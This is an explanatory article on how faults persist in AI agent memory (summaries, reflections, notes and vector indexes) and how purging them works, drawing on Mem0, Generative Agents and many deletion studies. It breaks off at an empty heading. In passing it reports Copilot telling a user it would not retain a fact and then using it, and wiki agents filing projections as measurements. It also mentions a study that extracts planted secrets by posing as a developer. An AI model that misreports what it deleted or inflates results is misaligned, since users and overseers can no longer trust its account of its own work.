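# Purging faulty agent content from summaries, reflections and vector embeddings

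## How agents build memories from earlier memories

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task in steps and calls other software. Each time the program runs the model, the model has only its trained parameters and its context, a limited amount of text that the program supplies. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents a long-term memory outside it. This memory is a store of texts from which software picks the relevant entries and adds them to the context.

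Some memory entries are raw records, which the system stored as they arrived, such as a user's message, the result of a tool call or a chunk of a document. Others are derived memories, which the agent's pipeline made from other memories, such as summaries, extracted facts, general conclusions, notes and learned skills. Derived memories make a faulty entry hard to remove. If a wrong record was in the context when the pipeline wrote a summary, the summary may contain the same error. Deleting the record would leave that copy in place, so purging the error means removing it from derived memories too.

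Derived memories are also numerous. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) used a language model to extract memories from a set of long recorded conversations, and it produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. They conclude that the model, not the user, wrote most of what such a store holds. This is true of systems that discard the transcript after extracting memories from it. If the store also kept the turns, derived memories would make up about a quarter of the entries in that run.

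### The write loop

A memory layer is software that sits between an application and its language model and manages the store. Mem0, an open-source example, has a typical write loop. According to its documentation, when the application passes it new messages, Mem0 looks up related memories, a language model extracts facts worth keeping (from "I prefer aisle seats" it makes "User prefers aisle seats"), and Mem0 drops redundant facts and indexes the rest for later searches. Before a later call to the model, the application searches the store and puts the best matches into the prompt. The text of a memory goes into one database, its numerical representation into a second and, in some configurations, its links to people and places into a third, so a single wrong fact can leave traces in three databases. By default Mem0 does not keep the full transcript, so the message that caused an error may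 no longer exist when someone discovers the error months later.

The writer is the model that produces derived memories, together with its prompt and version. A purge depends on the text the writer had in its context, some of which is older memory. In the original design of *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the extraction prompt held the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation. The model had also written that summary, so the extracted facts were partly based on derived material from the start. In a second call, the model compared each candidate fact with the ten most similar memories in the store and chose whether to add it, update an existing memory, delete one that it contradicted, or do nothing.

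Mem0 dropped the second call in April 2026, according to its package page. A single call now only adds memories, and Mem0's migration guide explains that when information changes, the new fact is stored beside the old one. The search ranking then has to bring up the current version. The old design could automatically remove a wrong fact when a later message contradicted it, but a wrong message could also make it remove a right fact. The new design keeps both facts, so somebody has to delete the wrong one by hand.

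Mem0's new design still includes older memories in the prompt for the model that writes new ones. The Commonplace project, which maintains its own knowledge-base system, reviewed Mem0's code in May 2026 in *Mem0*. It found that the extraction prompt contains a summary, recent messages, recently extracted memories and related older ones, and that it instructs the model to extract from the agent's replies as well as the user's messages. If an agent retrieves a wrong memory and repeats it to a customer, its answer can therefore be saved as a new memory. The prompt instructs the model to avoid extracting such repeated memories, but the code alone doesn't show how often the model complies.

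Ameur and colleagues describe the loop as "memories are written from memories". It can occur even without a memory layer. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gives the example of a chat in which the model receives only the last five messages. A user mentions where they live in message 1. By message 8, that message is no longer in the context, yet the model's reply still reflects the location. Message 1 was in the context when the model wrote message 4, and message 4 was still in the context when it wrote message 8.

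Some products also rewrite an entire memory store. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview on its agent platform, uses a Claude model to write a new store from an existing one and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. The model merges duplicates, replaces stale entries and adds its own conclusions, so any entry in the new store may be based on any part of the old store or the transcripts. But Dreams does not modify the old store, so an operator who has kept one from before a fault entered can go back to it.

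### Embeddings and similarity search

To find related memories, the software in these systems relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that represents a text. A separate model computes it in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

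cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To answer a query, the software embeds the query too and returns the memories whose arrows lie closest to it. A vector index, the data structure that stores the embeddings, speeds this up by letting the search skip most of them, at the price of an occasional miss. Mem0 also counts matching keywords and names, but in its open-source version these only re-rank the candidates that the embedding search has found.

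When an agent searches its memory by meaning, a question about refunds brings up a wrong record about refunds along with the summaries and notes that restate it in other words, since their embeddings lie close together. If the search returns a fixed number of entries and an operator deletes the record, the next-closest entry takes its place, and that entry may well be a paraphrase of the deleted record.

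### Reflections

Summaries and extracted facts stay fairly close to their sources, but a reflection is a general conclusion that an agent draws from several memories and stores as a new memory. Reflections in this form come from *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which describes a simulated village of 25 characters, each run by a language model. Everything a character perceives goes into a list called the memory stream. When the character has to act, the software scores every memory on how recently the character last used it, how important the model rated it when it was created (on a scale from 1 to 10) and how close its embedding is to that of the current situation. The memories with the highest combined scores go into the prompt.

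Importance ratings also trigger reflection. The software adds up the ratings of the latest events, and the character reflects once the sum passes 150. The model rated cleaning a room at 2 and asking someone out on a date at 8, so it would take about 75 events rated 2, or 19 rated 8, to trigger a reflection. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day.

Reflection runs in two stages. First, the software gives the model the character's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient questions those records could answer, such as what topic a student named Klaus Mueller is passionate about. It then uses each question as a search query, numbers the retrieved memories, and asks the model for five insights, each followed by the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8,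 15)". The software stores each insight with pointers to the cited memories.

The search in the second stage returns earlier reflections along with direct observations, so agents build reflections on other reflections. Park and colleagues describe the result as a tree, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract statements above them. An agent without these derived memories would have far less to purge, but it would perform worse. When the agent Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version with only observations chose the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often, although the two barely knew each other. With reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

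The stored pointers link each conclusion to the evidence the model cited, but a purge can't rely on them to find every memory that influenced the conclusion. A record among the 100 in the first stage can determine which question the model generates without being cited. What a system should store instead depends on how it defines a memory's lineage, the record of which memories each derived memory was made from.

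### A running example

In this example, a customer-support agent has ten raw records, r1 to r10. Record r4, a chunk of an internal help page, contains the false claim that large refunds need no approval, when a manager has to approve them. The agent's pipeline then writes four more texts.

| Text | Written from | Raw records behind it | What it contributes to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a summary | r1 to r5 | 5 | Repeats that large refunds need no approval |
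| s2, a summary | r6 to r10, with s1 in view | 10 | Describes later cases on the assumption that the rule in s1 holds |
| f1, a reflection | s1 and s2 | 10 | Concludes that large claims are best settled at once |
| n1, a note | f1, which it cites | 10 | Instructs the agent to pay large refunds immediately |

The third column gives each text's fan-in: the number of raw records that stand behind a memory, directly or through other memories.

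An operator now discovers the mistake and deletes r4. Thirteen texts remain, of which the nine raw records are sound and the four derived memories are faulty. Each faulty memory has an embedding, so a search about refunds still finds it. The embedding of r4 may also still be on disk if the index performed only a soft deletion, which marks an item as deleted so that searches skip it but keeps its data in storage. Here r4 is the root, the memory known to be faulty from which the purge starts. Its descendants are everything derived from it, directly or through other memories, which includes the four derived memories and all the embeddings made from faulty text. The writer did not have r4 in its context when it produced s2, f1 or n1. Because n1 does not contain the false claim about approval, a search for that sentence would miss the only text that contains instructions for the agent.

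The example assumes that all four descendants picked up the fault, but a real summary of five records might well leave out the fourth. Being a descendant means only that a memory could carry the fault. The example is also very small. Ameur and colleagues found that a writer that summarises whole sessions and also receives earlier summaries has a typical fan-in of more than a hundred turns, any of which might be the faulty one.

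### Bad records and bad writers

In the example, the fault came from outside with a bad record, but a record that was correct when it arrived can also become faulty later. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, a method for repairing agent memories, consider three events that can invalidate a stored item: someone deletes it, someone corrects it, or the interface of a tool it describes changes. When the interface changes, a stored procedure for calling the tool becomes wrong even though nobody made a mistake, and so does every skill that the agent built on it.

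Errors can also come from the memory writer. Suppose that r4 correctly says that refunds *under 50 dollars* need no approval. After the pipeline has written s1, the company ships a new prompt for its memory writer, and under this prompt the model tends to drop conditions from rules. The new release writes s2 and f1, which both say that refunds of any size need no approval. The company notices and goes back to the old release, which then writes n1 from f1. Both s2 and f1 are roots, because the faulty release wrote them, and n1 is a descendant, although a sound release wrote it. The summary s1 is fine, and an operator who looks for the error in r1 to r10 won't find it.

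When the release that writes memories is faulty, every memory it wrote is a root, and the operator has to be able to list them all. Each memory therefore has to record the version of the model and prompt that produced it. In the Mem0 code that the Commonplace project reviewed, the default records are not enough to reconstruct the prompt version, the model's response or the exact passage behind a given memory. Without version records, the operator can use timestamps instead and treat everything written between the release and its withdrawal as suspect. If the company was testing two releases side by side at the time, this also makes the sound release's memories suspect.

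The repairs differ as well. If a record is bad, the same writer can run again on the nine that remain. If the writer is bad, all ten records are usable but the writer has to change, since running the same release again would be liable to repeat the mistake. This second repair is harder for a system that kept only extracted facts, because the faulty release's output may be all that is left of the original messages. In both cases, the fault spreads from root to descendants. Zhao and colleagues allow any stored item to be a root, including derived ones, so their procedure applies unchanged to a bad writer once the operator has the list.

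### Ending influence and preventing recovery

Someone who wants content removed from an agent's memory may only want to stop it from affecting what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues define their task this way, and repair the derived memory that the agent can still draw on. Ohrimenko likewise notes that deletion need not be physical, as long as the deleted messages can no longer enter the model's context. By this standard, flagging the content is enough if every search excludes flagged content. An operator may prefer to keep the withdrawn texts, out of the agent's reach, to study how the fault spread.

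The other aim is to make the content unrecoverable, even by someone who later obtains the disks. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code and later asks it to forget the message. The code may survive in an extracted fact, a summary and a profile entry, and also in unused database pages, the vector index and last night's backup. A thief could read it from any of these, even if the agent never uses it again. Ameur and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one in their earlier work, which was how to repair a memory when a source turns out to be wrong.

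Faulty content mainly calls for the first aim. The claim that large refunds need no approval does harm when an agent acts on it, so a copy in an old backup is harmless until somebody restores the backup. Private content calls for both aims, as does content that is both private and false, such as a mistaken note that a named customer has committed fraud.

Much of the research on forgetting in agents starts from private facts like Alice's door code, and some of its results apply to faults better than others. A wrong rule passes from message to summary to profile just as a door code does, so findings about where copies end up are relevant to both. Defences against storage theft matter much less for the refund rule. A wrong rule is also harder to search for, because it still works when paraphrased, while a door code has to be copied exactly to be useful to a thief. A forgotten door code should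 leave a gap, but the wrong rule has to be replaced with a correct one because the support agent still needs to know who approves large refunds.

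## How a fault survives in summaries, reflections and cited notes

A derived memory may copy the false refund rule in record r4 word for word, reword it, or merge it with true statements from other records. It may drop a qualifier or source label that would have made a reader cautious, and later notes may repeat the claim until it looks well supported. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, finds that the usual ways of forgetting alter only one representation of a record. Some systems rank old memories lower in search and others let the user delete the displayed entry, but both leave the summaries and embeddings made from that entry in place.

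### Exact copies

An exact copy is the easiest form to find because an operator can search every store for the string. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often summaries contain such copies and which kinds of deletion remove them. They took 500 sets of chat sessions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations with questions about them, and planted three secrets in each set. Each secret was a sentence of the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", inserted into a user message unrelated to the benchmark's question. There are about 5.6 billion possible tokens, so an agent that outputs the right one must have taken it from its memory.

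The memory pipeline either stored the user's messages unchanged, reduced them to key personal facts, or reduced each session to one sentence. For each query, it added the one, three or six closest entries to the prompt. The researchers tried to extract the token by asking for it directly, asking in general terms what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer requesting a debug dump. With raw messages, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B revealed the token in 73% of cases on average, compared with 29% with key facts and 27% with one-sentence summaries. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 70%, 28% and 2%. The agents lost little ordinary usefulness. With key facts, Gemma's share of correct answers to questions about the user fell from 57% to 52%.

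So summarising drops most random strings. In a smaller test with 50 conversations, Chen and colleagues compared five deletion modes to see what happens to the remaining strings when the user asks the agent to forget. The last column shows how often Gemma still produced the token when the memory held key facts.

| Mode | Raw text | Summaries | Token recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
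| Raw text only | Token removed, old embeddings kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw text plus new summaries | Token removed, new embeddings | Written again from the cleaned text | 0% |
| Full purge | Token removed, new embeddings, empty entries dropped | Same treatment | 0% |
| Tombstone | Redaction marker in place of the token, new embeddings | Same treatment | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the token survived 22% of the time after raw-only deletion and never under the three modes that also treated the summaries. With Gemma and one-sentence summaries, it survived 19% of the time after raw-only deletion. The first two rows of the table are identical, so about 20% is the rate at which the summariser had copied the token in the first place. Deleting the raw text had no measurable effect on that rate.

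The zeros come from a small sample. If each of the 50 conversations counts as one trial, finding no recoveries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6% in any one setting. Chen and colleagues also note that they counted only exact matches, whereas real deletion requests concern facts that a model can paraphrase.

For faulty content, the 20% is probably too low, because a summariser keeps meaning better than it keeps random strings. Chen and colleagues saw this when their agents had to recall ordinary facts. As summarisation became stronger, Gemma's recall of facts that a paraphrase can convey stayed at about 44%, while its recall of facts that depend on an exact token fell from 40% to 32%. A faulty rule such as "Large refunds need no approval" can be paraphrased, so it belongs with the facts that survive. The zeros are probably too optimistic, because full purge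 and tombstone work by finding the token in every summary and removing it, and a reworded rule has no fixed string to find. Only the mode that rewrites the summaries can avoid this search, since it needs the fault located only in the raw text.

### Rewording and indirect traces

A writer rarely repeats a rule in its original words, and the agent's replies may apply the rule without stating it. "Your 800-dollar refund is on its way" contains no claim about approvals, but the agent may well have written it because of r4. Ohrimenko showed the same effect with a private fact on Google's Gemini in August 2026. A user told the assistant "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether one could swim in it, and which museums to visit. The user then deleted the two exchanges that contained the word Paris, but the conversation still held a reply about swimming in the Seine and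 a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, including a preferred city, Gemini named Paris.

Other assistants failed more directly. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its "Saved memories" and told the user it would not retain the fact, but referred to it later in the chat because the chat history still contained it. ChatGPT brought up a fact in the next exchange after the user asked it to forget that fact. These single demonstrations give no failure rate, but Ohrimenko also ran a larger test with 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. After the user asked for one statement to be forgotten, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, which received the whole conversation, still answered 96% of the questions about it. Its successor, gpt-5-nano, answered 98.5%.

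In a second set of longer facts about fictitious authors, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on the facts it was asked to forget rose from 89% to 95% after the requests. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request restated the fact, which put it closer to the question in the model's context. An operator who adds the note "ignore the old rule that large refunds need no approval" runs the same risk, because the note repeats the rule.

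Searching by meaning instead of by exact words has limited benefit. For 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko deleted every message whose embedding's cosine similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 left 9% of the forgotten facts answerable, but accuracy on facts nobody had asked to delete fell from 100% to 86%. At 0.1, the deletion was about as thorough as Ohrimenko's own method, but accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. A good threshold for one dataset also doesn't transfer to another. At 0.8, about 80% of the forgotten facts remained answerable in this dataset, compared with 40% in a different set of conversations.

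Ohrimenko's method, a system called DeLLM, uses similarity only to find the message to delete. It records which messages were in the context of each reply, and it deletes every reply that the message could have influenced, directly or through other replies. In the test with 100 people, this left 2.5% of the forgotten facts answerable and did not damage the rest. DeLLM could be this strict because it gave the model at most five relevant earlier messages at a time. If every context had included the latest exchange, as in most chatbots, deleting one message would have meant deleting everything after it. The facts about one person were also fairly distinct from each other, which made similarity search easier than it would be in a support agent's memory, where half the entries may concern refunds.

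Some kinds of claim are also easier to recover after deletion than others. *MemCut* (2026), a study of deletion in three agent memory systems, sorted deleted facts by how the supporting evidence relates to the deletion request. The type it calls relation chains remained the most recoverable after a cleanup in 12 of 16 configurations. The evidence for these facts names the right people and firms but uses different words from the question or the request, which may hide it from a similarity search. Note n1 is like this, since it never mentions approval. Relation chains were also the hardest type for the agents to answer before any deletion, at 81% against 90% to 96% for the others.

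### Summaries that pass a detector

An operator might run a classifier over the store and remove whatever it flags, instead of searching for the known fault. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on hostile language in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They simulated Reddit-style threads that began with a political post and in which agents replied in turn. Each thread ran twice with the same post, random seeds and later agents. The researchers told the first agent to reply with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions in both runs, so any difference in their messages must come from the first agent.

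The later agents did not read the full thread. They saw the message that they were answering and a running summary of under 80 words, which a model updated after every turn. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for flagging. Wang and colleagues define the sub-threshold propagation gap as the difference in later toxicity between the two runs, counting only cases in which the summary itself would pass the filter:

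gap = E[toxicity of next message | summary score < 0.5, hostile run] − E[toxicity of next message | summary score < 0.5, neutral run].

Across 200 pairs with GPT-4o-mini, every summary passed the classifier. Summaries in the hostile runs scored 0.085 on average, but the messages written after them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the neutral runs. That gap of 0.140 hardly changed when the researchers lowered the threshold as far as 0.03. One of the summaries that passed describes a discussion that "has become heated". It contains no insult, but the next agent can still learn from it what sort of conversation it is joining.

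Part of that gap came from the message the agent was answering, which was sometimes openly toxic in the hostile runs. When the agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, so the summary alone accounts for much of the effect. The summariser's instructions also asked it to capture the "tone of the discussion", which made the problem more likely.

Wang and colleagues found that rewriting the finished summary whenever it scored above 0.5 left a gap of 0.086, while removing toxic messages before the summariser read them left 0.0004. They conclude that a system has to clean its inputs before it compresses them. The evidence for this is weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its gap was only 0.015 before any treatment, about a tenth of the size. Rewriting summaries reduced it to 0.003 and cleaning the messages first reduced it to 0.005, a difference well within the margin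 of error. In branching threads, where many agents reply to one post, the gap with GPT-4o-mini was 0.049. The effect is real in these simulations, but its size and the best place to intervene depend on the model and the layout.

The toxicity numbers don't apply to the refund rule, because toxicity is a tone and the rule is a claim. But testing derived memories with a detector built for the original fault is risky in both cases. A check for the statement "no approval needed" would catch s1 but miss s2, which assumes the rule without stating it.

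### Lost qualifiers and sources

Compression can also introduce a fault when the source was careful. For example, a customer might write that large refunds "probably" go through without a manager, and the summary might drop the "probably". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave similarly tentative remarks to Mem0 and to LangMem, another product that extracts facts from conversations. A typical remark was that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to admin, when her real access level was viewer. Both products stored admin access as a fact in every trial, while a control store that kept each message verbatim never did.

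Kwon tested the effect of wording by putting the same false claim, that Alice is an admin, directly into a prompt in seven versions and asking five models to decide on access requests. When the claim was stated flatly, every model granted all the requests that an admin would have been entitled to. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models granted no requests wrongly, while the other three wrongly granted 24% to 40% of all requests. Adding that "a user states" it made a clear difference only for the smallest Claude model, and adding a forged reference to a "system of record" made none. The models evidently responded to how certain the sentence sounded and very little to where it came from.

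This can happen without an attacker. Kwon also gave both products realistic sessions in which Alice really had been an admin and later lost the role. When the same session mentioned the change, both stored the correct level. When the change happened outside that session, both kept the old role without marking it as out of date, and the agent granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each condition had only 16 requests, and one independent researcher ran the whole study using constructed scenarios. The 100% and 0% conversion rates come from ten planted remarks, so they show a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule.

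A missing source label harms the agent's decisions less than a missing "probably" does, on Kwon's evidence, but it hinders a later purge more. An operator who learns that one customer's account was unreliable can't find the entries based on it if they no longer mention the customer. *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports a related failure in wikis that people and agents maintain together. Agents filed projections as measurements, and in one case a metric counted a model's hedged answers as positive results. An audit was able to catch the inflated numbers because the wiki recorded where each experiment's data came from.

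The model that writes the memory can also be the one that guesses what the user meant. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied what happens when a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous request and the user then corrects it. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo "for tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user explains that it is an engineering review of a failed rollout, and the assistant adds the root causes but keeps the polished tone of a board paper. Lin and colleagues built 290 tasks like this in writing, planning and coding, and ran them on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored how much of the abandoned reading remained in the final answer. The scores can exceed 1, so they are not percentages.

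The average score, where higher is worse, was 0.177 when the model could see the full conversation. It rose to 0.228 when a summary replaced the conversation, and to 0.295 when the replacement was a ledger, a record that holds one current version of the task. Asking the model to keep a list of possible readings was much worse, at 1.029, apparently because nothing removed the readings that the user had ruled out. Summaries also raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, so a developer who looked only at success would prefer them. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of the summaries had turned an open question into a settled one.

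Coding tasks were the most vulnerable, with twice the contamination of writing tasks. An early assumption about an interface gets built into function signatures and data structures, so a local edit doesn't remove it. In a small follow-up, the researchers told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. Lin and colleagues treat this as a check on the mechanism, not a remedy, and concede that the order of the messages could explain part of their results.

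This is closer to faulty content than the privacy studies are, because the user has supplied the right belief to replace a wrong one. But all the residue arose within a single short dialogue, not in long-term memory. When a store adds a new fact beside the old one, as Mem0 now does, the model that writes the next memory may have both in its context, much as Lin's models did after an ordinary clarification.

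Repeated rewriting can degrade even good material. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents condensed records of tasks that they had already solved, or that came with correct solutions, into a growing text of lessons. Their performance improved briefly or held steady, then declined, in some cases below that of the same agents without memory. An operator looking for the source of this fault would not find a false raw record.

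### Notes that confirm one another

After r4 is gone, an agent that searches for the refund policy finds s1, s2, f1 and n1, which all repeat r4's false claim. They look like four pieces of evidence to a reader, or to a model that weighs up its context. Suppose that a note is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, four independent notes multiply them by 4⁴ = 256, which makes the claim about 99.6% likely. Four copies of one note add no evidence beyond the first, so they multiply the odds by 4 only once, which makes the claim 80% likely.

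*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) uses the term false promotion for storing a claim as lasting knowledge because it recurs, although the repetitions share an origin. Five agents that report the same thing may each have discovered it independently, or they may all have read the same stale note. In synthetic tests with a mix of independent, copied, outdated and adversarial claims, a rule that promoted whatever recurred was wrong about 59.7% of the memories it stored. Counting distinct sources instead of repetitions did no better, at 62.5%, because sources that copy each other still count as distinct. The paper's proposed policy groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or a parent event, counts each group once, and checks for counterevidence. Its error rate was 4.0%, with 15.1% of candidates sent to human review.

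Results were worse on real records. The repetition rule promoted all 120 candidate memories, most of them from recorded runs of Qi and colleagues' own project, so its error rate of 44.2% is the share of candidates that were bad. Grouping by shared origin cut this to 3.2% but sent 69% of the candidates to a person. A much simpler rule, having a person review every candidate whose sources were not independent, did about as well with less reviewing. Qi and colleagues then took 133 candidates from runs of publicly available coding agents, and after adjudication none was safe to store automatically. The two reviewers had at first agreed on only 58.6% of the labels, so even people find these judgements hard. The study covers only what to let into memory and has not yet measured the harm that a falsely promoted memory does later.

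Faults also survive in memory that agents share. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules that admit a claim because other agents agree with it, because it fits what is already stored, or because its source has authority. Each rule let some false claims through to the final answer. The appearance of the second source mattered more than whether the claim was true.

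An auditor can identify s2, f1 and n1 as copies by following their citations back to s1, but citations are often incomplete. For nearly 60% of memories whose cited sources did not fully support them, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found the missing support elsewhere in the history that preceded the write. Two notes with no citation in common may therefore still rest on the same uncited record.

A pipeline that edits notes in place can also create circular citations. If every note is final once written, citations can only point backwards, and each chain ends at a raw record. But if the pipeline can rewrite f1 after n1 exists, f1 can cite n1 while n1 cites f1. Deleting r4 and s1 then leaves the two notes supporting each other, with no raw record in the chain to check.

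### Why nobody can cut the fault out of a blended summary

Agent memory systems routinely merge related entries, and a merge that preserves every detail also preserves errors. *MEMOIR* (2026), a system for managing agent memory over long tasks, instructs a model to fuse related entries into one concise paragraph that keeps every unique detail. It accepts the merge only if at least 60% of a panel of model judges find it lossless, at least 45% of the original content words survive, and the text is at least a tenth shorter. Because these checks compare the merge with its inputs, they can catch an invented claim but not a false one already in the inputs. In one case they stopped a merge that had turned a passing mention of a painting into a separate fact. Since up to 55% of the content words may change, a search for a false claim's old wording may no longer find it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes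 similar persistence when a model repeatedly rewrites a memory, with a wrong claim in one version carrying through to the next alongside the valid facts.

The summary s1 shows why this is hard to undo. Suppose that its five sources are as follows.

- r1: a customer received a 30-dollar refund the same day and was pleased.
- r2: a customer waited nine days for a 900-dollar refund and complained.
- r3: a colleague mentioned that the 900-dollar refund was with a manager.
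- r4: the help page states, wrongly, that large refunds need no approval.
- r5: a customer asked whether refunds go back to the original card.

The writer's output reads, "Refunds of any size can go out the same day, as no approval is needed. The nine-day wait for a 900-dollar refund was an avoidable delay that upset the customer. Customers ask whether refunds go to the original card."

An operator who knows about r4 would start by cutting "as no approval is needed". The rest of the first sentence would still contain the promise of same-day payment for refunds of any size. Cutting the whole sentence would remove the true observation about the 30-dollar refund, which was the only trace of r1. The second sentence doesn't mention approval, but the word "avoidable" is a conclusion from r4. Deleting that sentence too would remove the customer's nine-day wait and the complaint from the summary.

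Some of the damage is an omission. The colleague's remark in r3 is the best clue to the real policy, but s1 leaves it out, perhaps because a manager's involvement made no sense to a writer that had just read r4. Deleting text can't restore a remark that the fault kept out of the summary. Covering the false clause with a redaction marker doesn't help much either, because the surrounding text still hints at the refund rule, much as the mention of the Seine hinted at Paris. The tombstones in the test by Chen and colleagues worked because they covered random tokens, which nothing in the surrounding text hints at.

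In general, removing a sentence undoes a record's influence only if the writer handled the records separately. Let W(R) be the summary that the writer produces from a set of records R. Cutting is exact when

W({r1, …, r5}) = w(r1) + w(r2) + w(r3) + w(r4) + w(r5),

where each w(r) is a passage that depends on one record alone and + means placing passages side by side. The operator could then delete w(r4) and keep the other four. A list of extracted facts sometimes comes close to this. A summary doesn't, because the writer selects, connects and interprets the records in view of each other, and that is what makes it shorter than a list. What the operator wants is W({r1, r2, r3, r5}), and no selection of sentences from s1 will produce it.

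## What deletion leaves behind in embeddings and vector indexes

An embedding, unlike a summary, comes from a single text. An operator who rewrites s1 correctly still has to replace its old embedding, and copies of that embedding may remain in the index file, a cache and a backup. Some of these leftovers mislead the agent immediately, while others have no effect until they are accidentally put back into use.

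### How a graph index stores and finds embeddings

Many vector databases use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a network with several layers described in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016). Each embedding is a node linked to a limited number of other nodes, most of them close by. The bottom layer contains every node. A random draw sets the highest layer each node appears in, so each layer holds a small fraction of the nodes in the one below. If that fraction is one sixteenth, an index of a million embeddings has about 3,900 nodes in the third layer from the bottom and 15 in the fifth.

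A search starts at a fixed node in the top layer. The software compares the query with that node's neighbours, moves to the closest one and repeats this until no neighbour is closer. It then drops down a layer and continues from the same node. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the closest nodes found so far, and stops when the nearest unexplored candidate is further from the query than the furthest node on the list.

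To insert an embedding, the software searches for the nodes nearest to it and links them to the new node in both directions. If a neighbour then has too many links, the software removes some, but only from that neighbour's list, so some links end up running one way.

These one-way links make a node awkward to remove, because its own list doesn't show every node that points to it. According to *MERIT* (2026), which proposes a faster deletion method, the software has to find every list that contains the deleted node, clear those entries and repair the broken connections. Existing repair methods can still miss affected nodes, and they make deletion much slower than insertion. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) explains that without a repair, searches that used to pass through the node hit a dead end and accuracy falls. If the only route to r5, the sound record about refunds to the original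 card, ran through r4, removing r4 and its links would also hide r5 from searches.

### Soft deletion, compaction and rebuilding

*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares three ways to delete from HNSW. Soft deletion only flags the node. Physical deletion removes the node and every link to it, without adding new links. Rebuilding creates a new graph from the remaining embeddings. In one test, the researchers kept 500,000 image descriptors in an index, replaced 100,000 of them in each round, and measured how often the true nearest neighbour was among the ten results.

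Soft deletion was the fastest method, but its accuracy kept falling each round. Accuracy under physical deletion levelled off, and rebuilding the index gave the best search performance. Because accuracy fell to 81.6% with physical deletion alone, Yamashita and colleagues had to alternate one round of soft deletion with one rebuild to keep it above 84%.

*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports a different order, with accuracy falling fastest when the software removed nodes without re-linking their neighbours. One possible reason is that Yamashita and colleagues filter out flagged nodes only after the search finishes, so a search can return fewer live results than requested, and eventually none. A purge could cause this even in an index with few deletions overall. If a faulty release wrote 30 notes about refunds and the operator flags them all, a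 search for the ten nearest notes may find only flagged ones and return nothing.

Some databases clean up flagged entries later, in a step called compaction. Qdrant, an open-source vector database, divides its data into segments. To limit disk access, it waits until the share of deleted entries in a segment passes a threshold, then rebuilds the segment without them. Its documentation gives 0.2 as an example threshold. If a segment of 10,000 entries holds r4 and the four texts derived from it, deleting those five entries marks only 0.05% of the segment as deleted. At the example setting, the old vectors could stay on disk until unrelated deletions push the share above 20%.

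A deleted entry's data can also be removed when a new vector reuses its slot. *Curator* (2024), a paper on indexes that many customers share, describes this process in HNSW, where reusing the slot overwrites the old data and updates the links around it. But the operator usually can't tell when that will happen.

### A corrected text with its old embedding

Suppose an operator finds that a summary's whole passage on refunds is wrong and rewrites the summary to cover only delivery times. If the software doesn't compute a new embedding, searches still compare queries with the old one. In a toy two-dimensional example, a query about refunds points at 0 degrees and a query about delivery at 90. The old embedding points at 20 degrees, and the correct new one at 80.

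| Embedding in the index | Similarity to the refund query | Similarity to the delivery query |
|---|---|---|
| Old, at 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| New, at 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 |

If the old embedding stays in place, then from the next search on, the agent gets a text about delivery when it asks about refunds, and probably misses that text when it asks about delivery.

A small correction may barely change the embedding. "Large refunds need no approval" and "Large refunds need a manager's approval" share most of their words, and a search for either would probably find the other. The greater risk here is that some vector databases store a copy of the text beside its vector and return that copy with each match. If an operator corrected the main table but not this copy, the agent would keep reading the old rule.

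### Why an embedding can't be edited by subtraction

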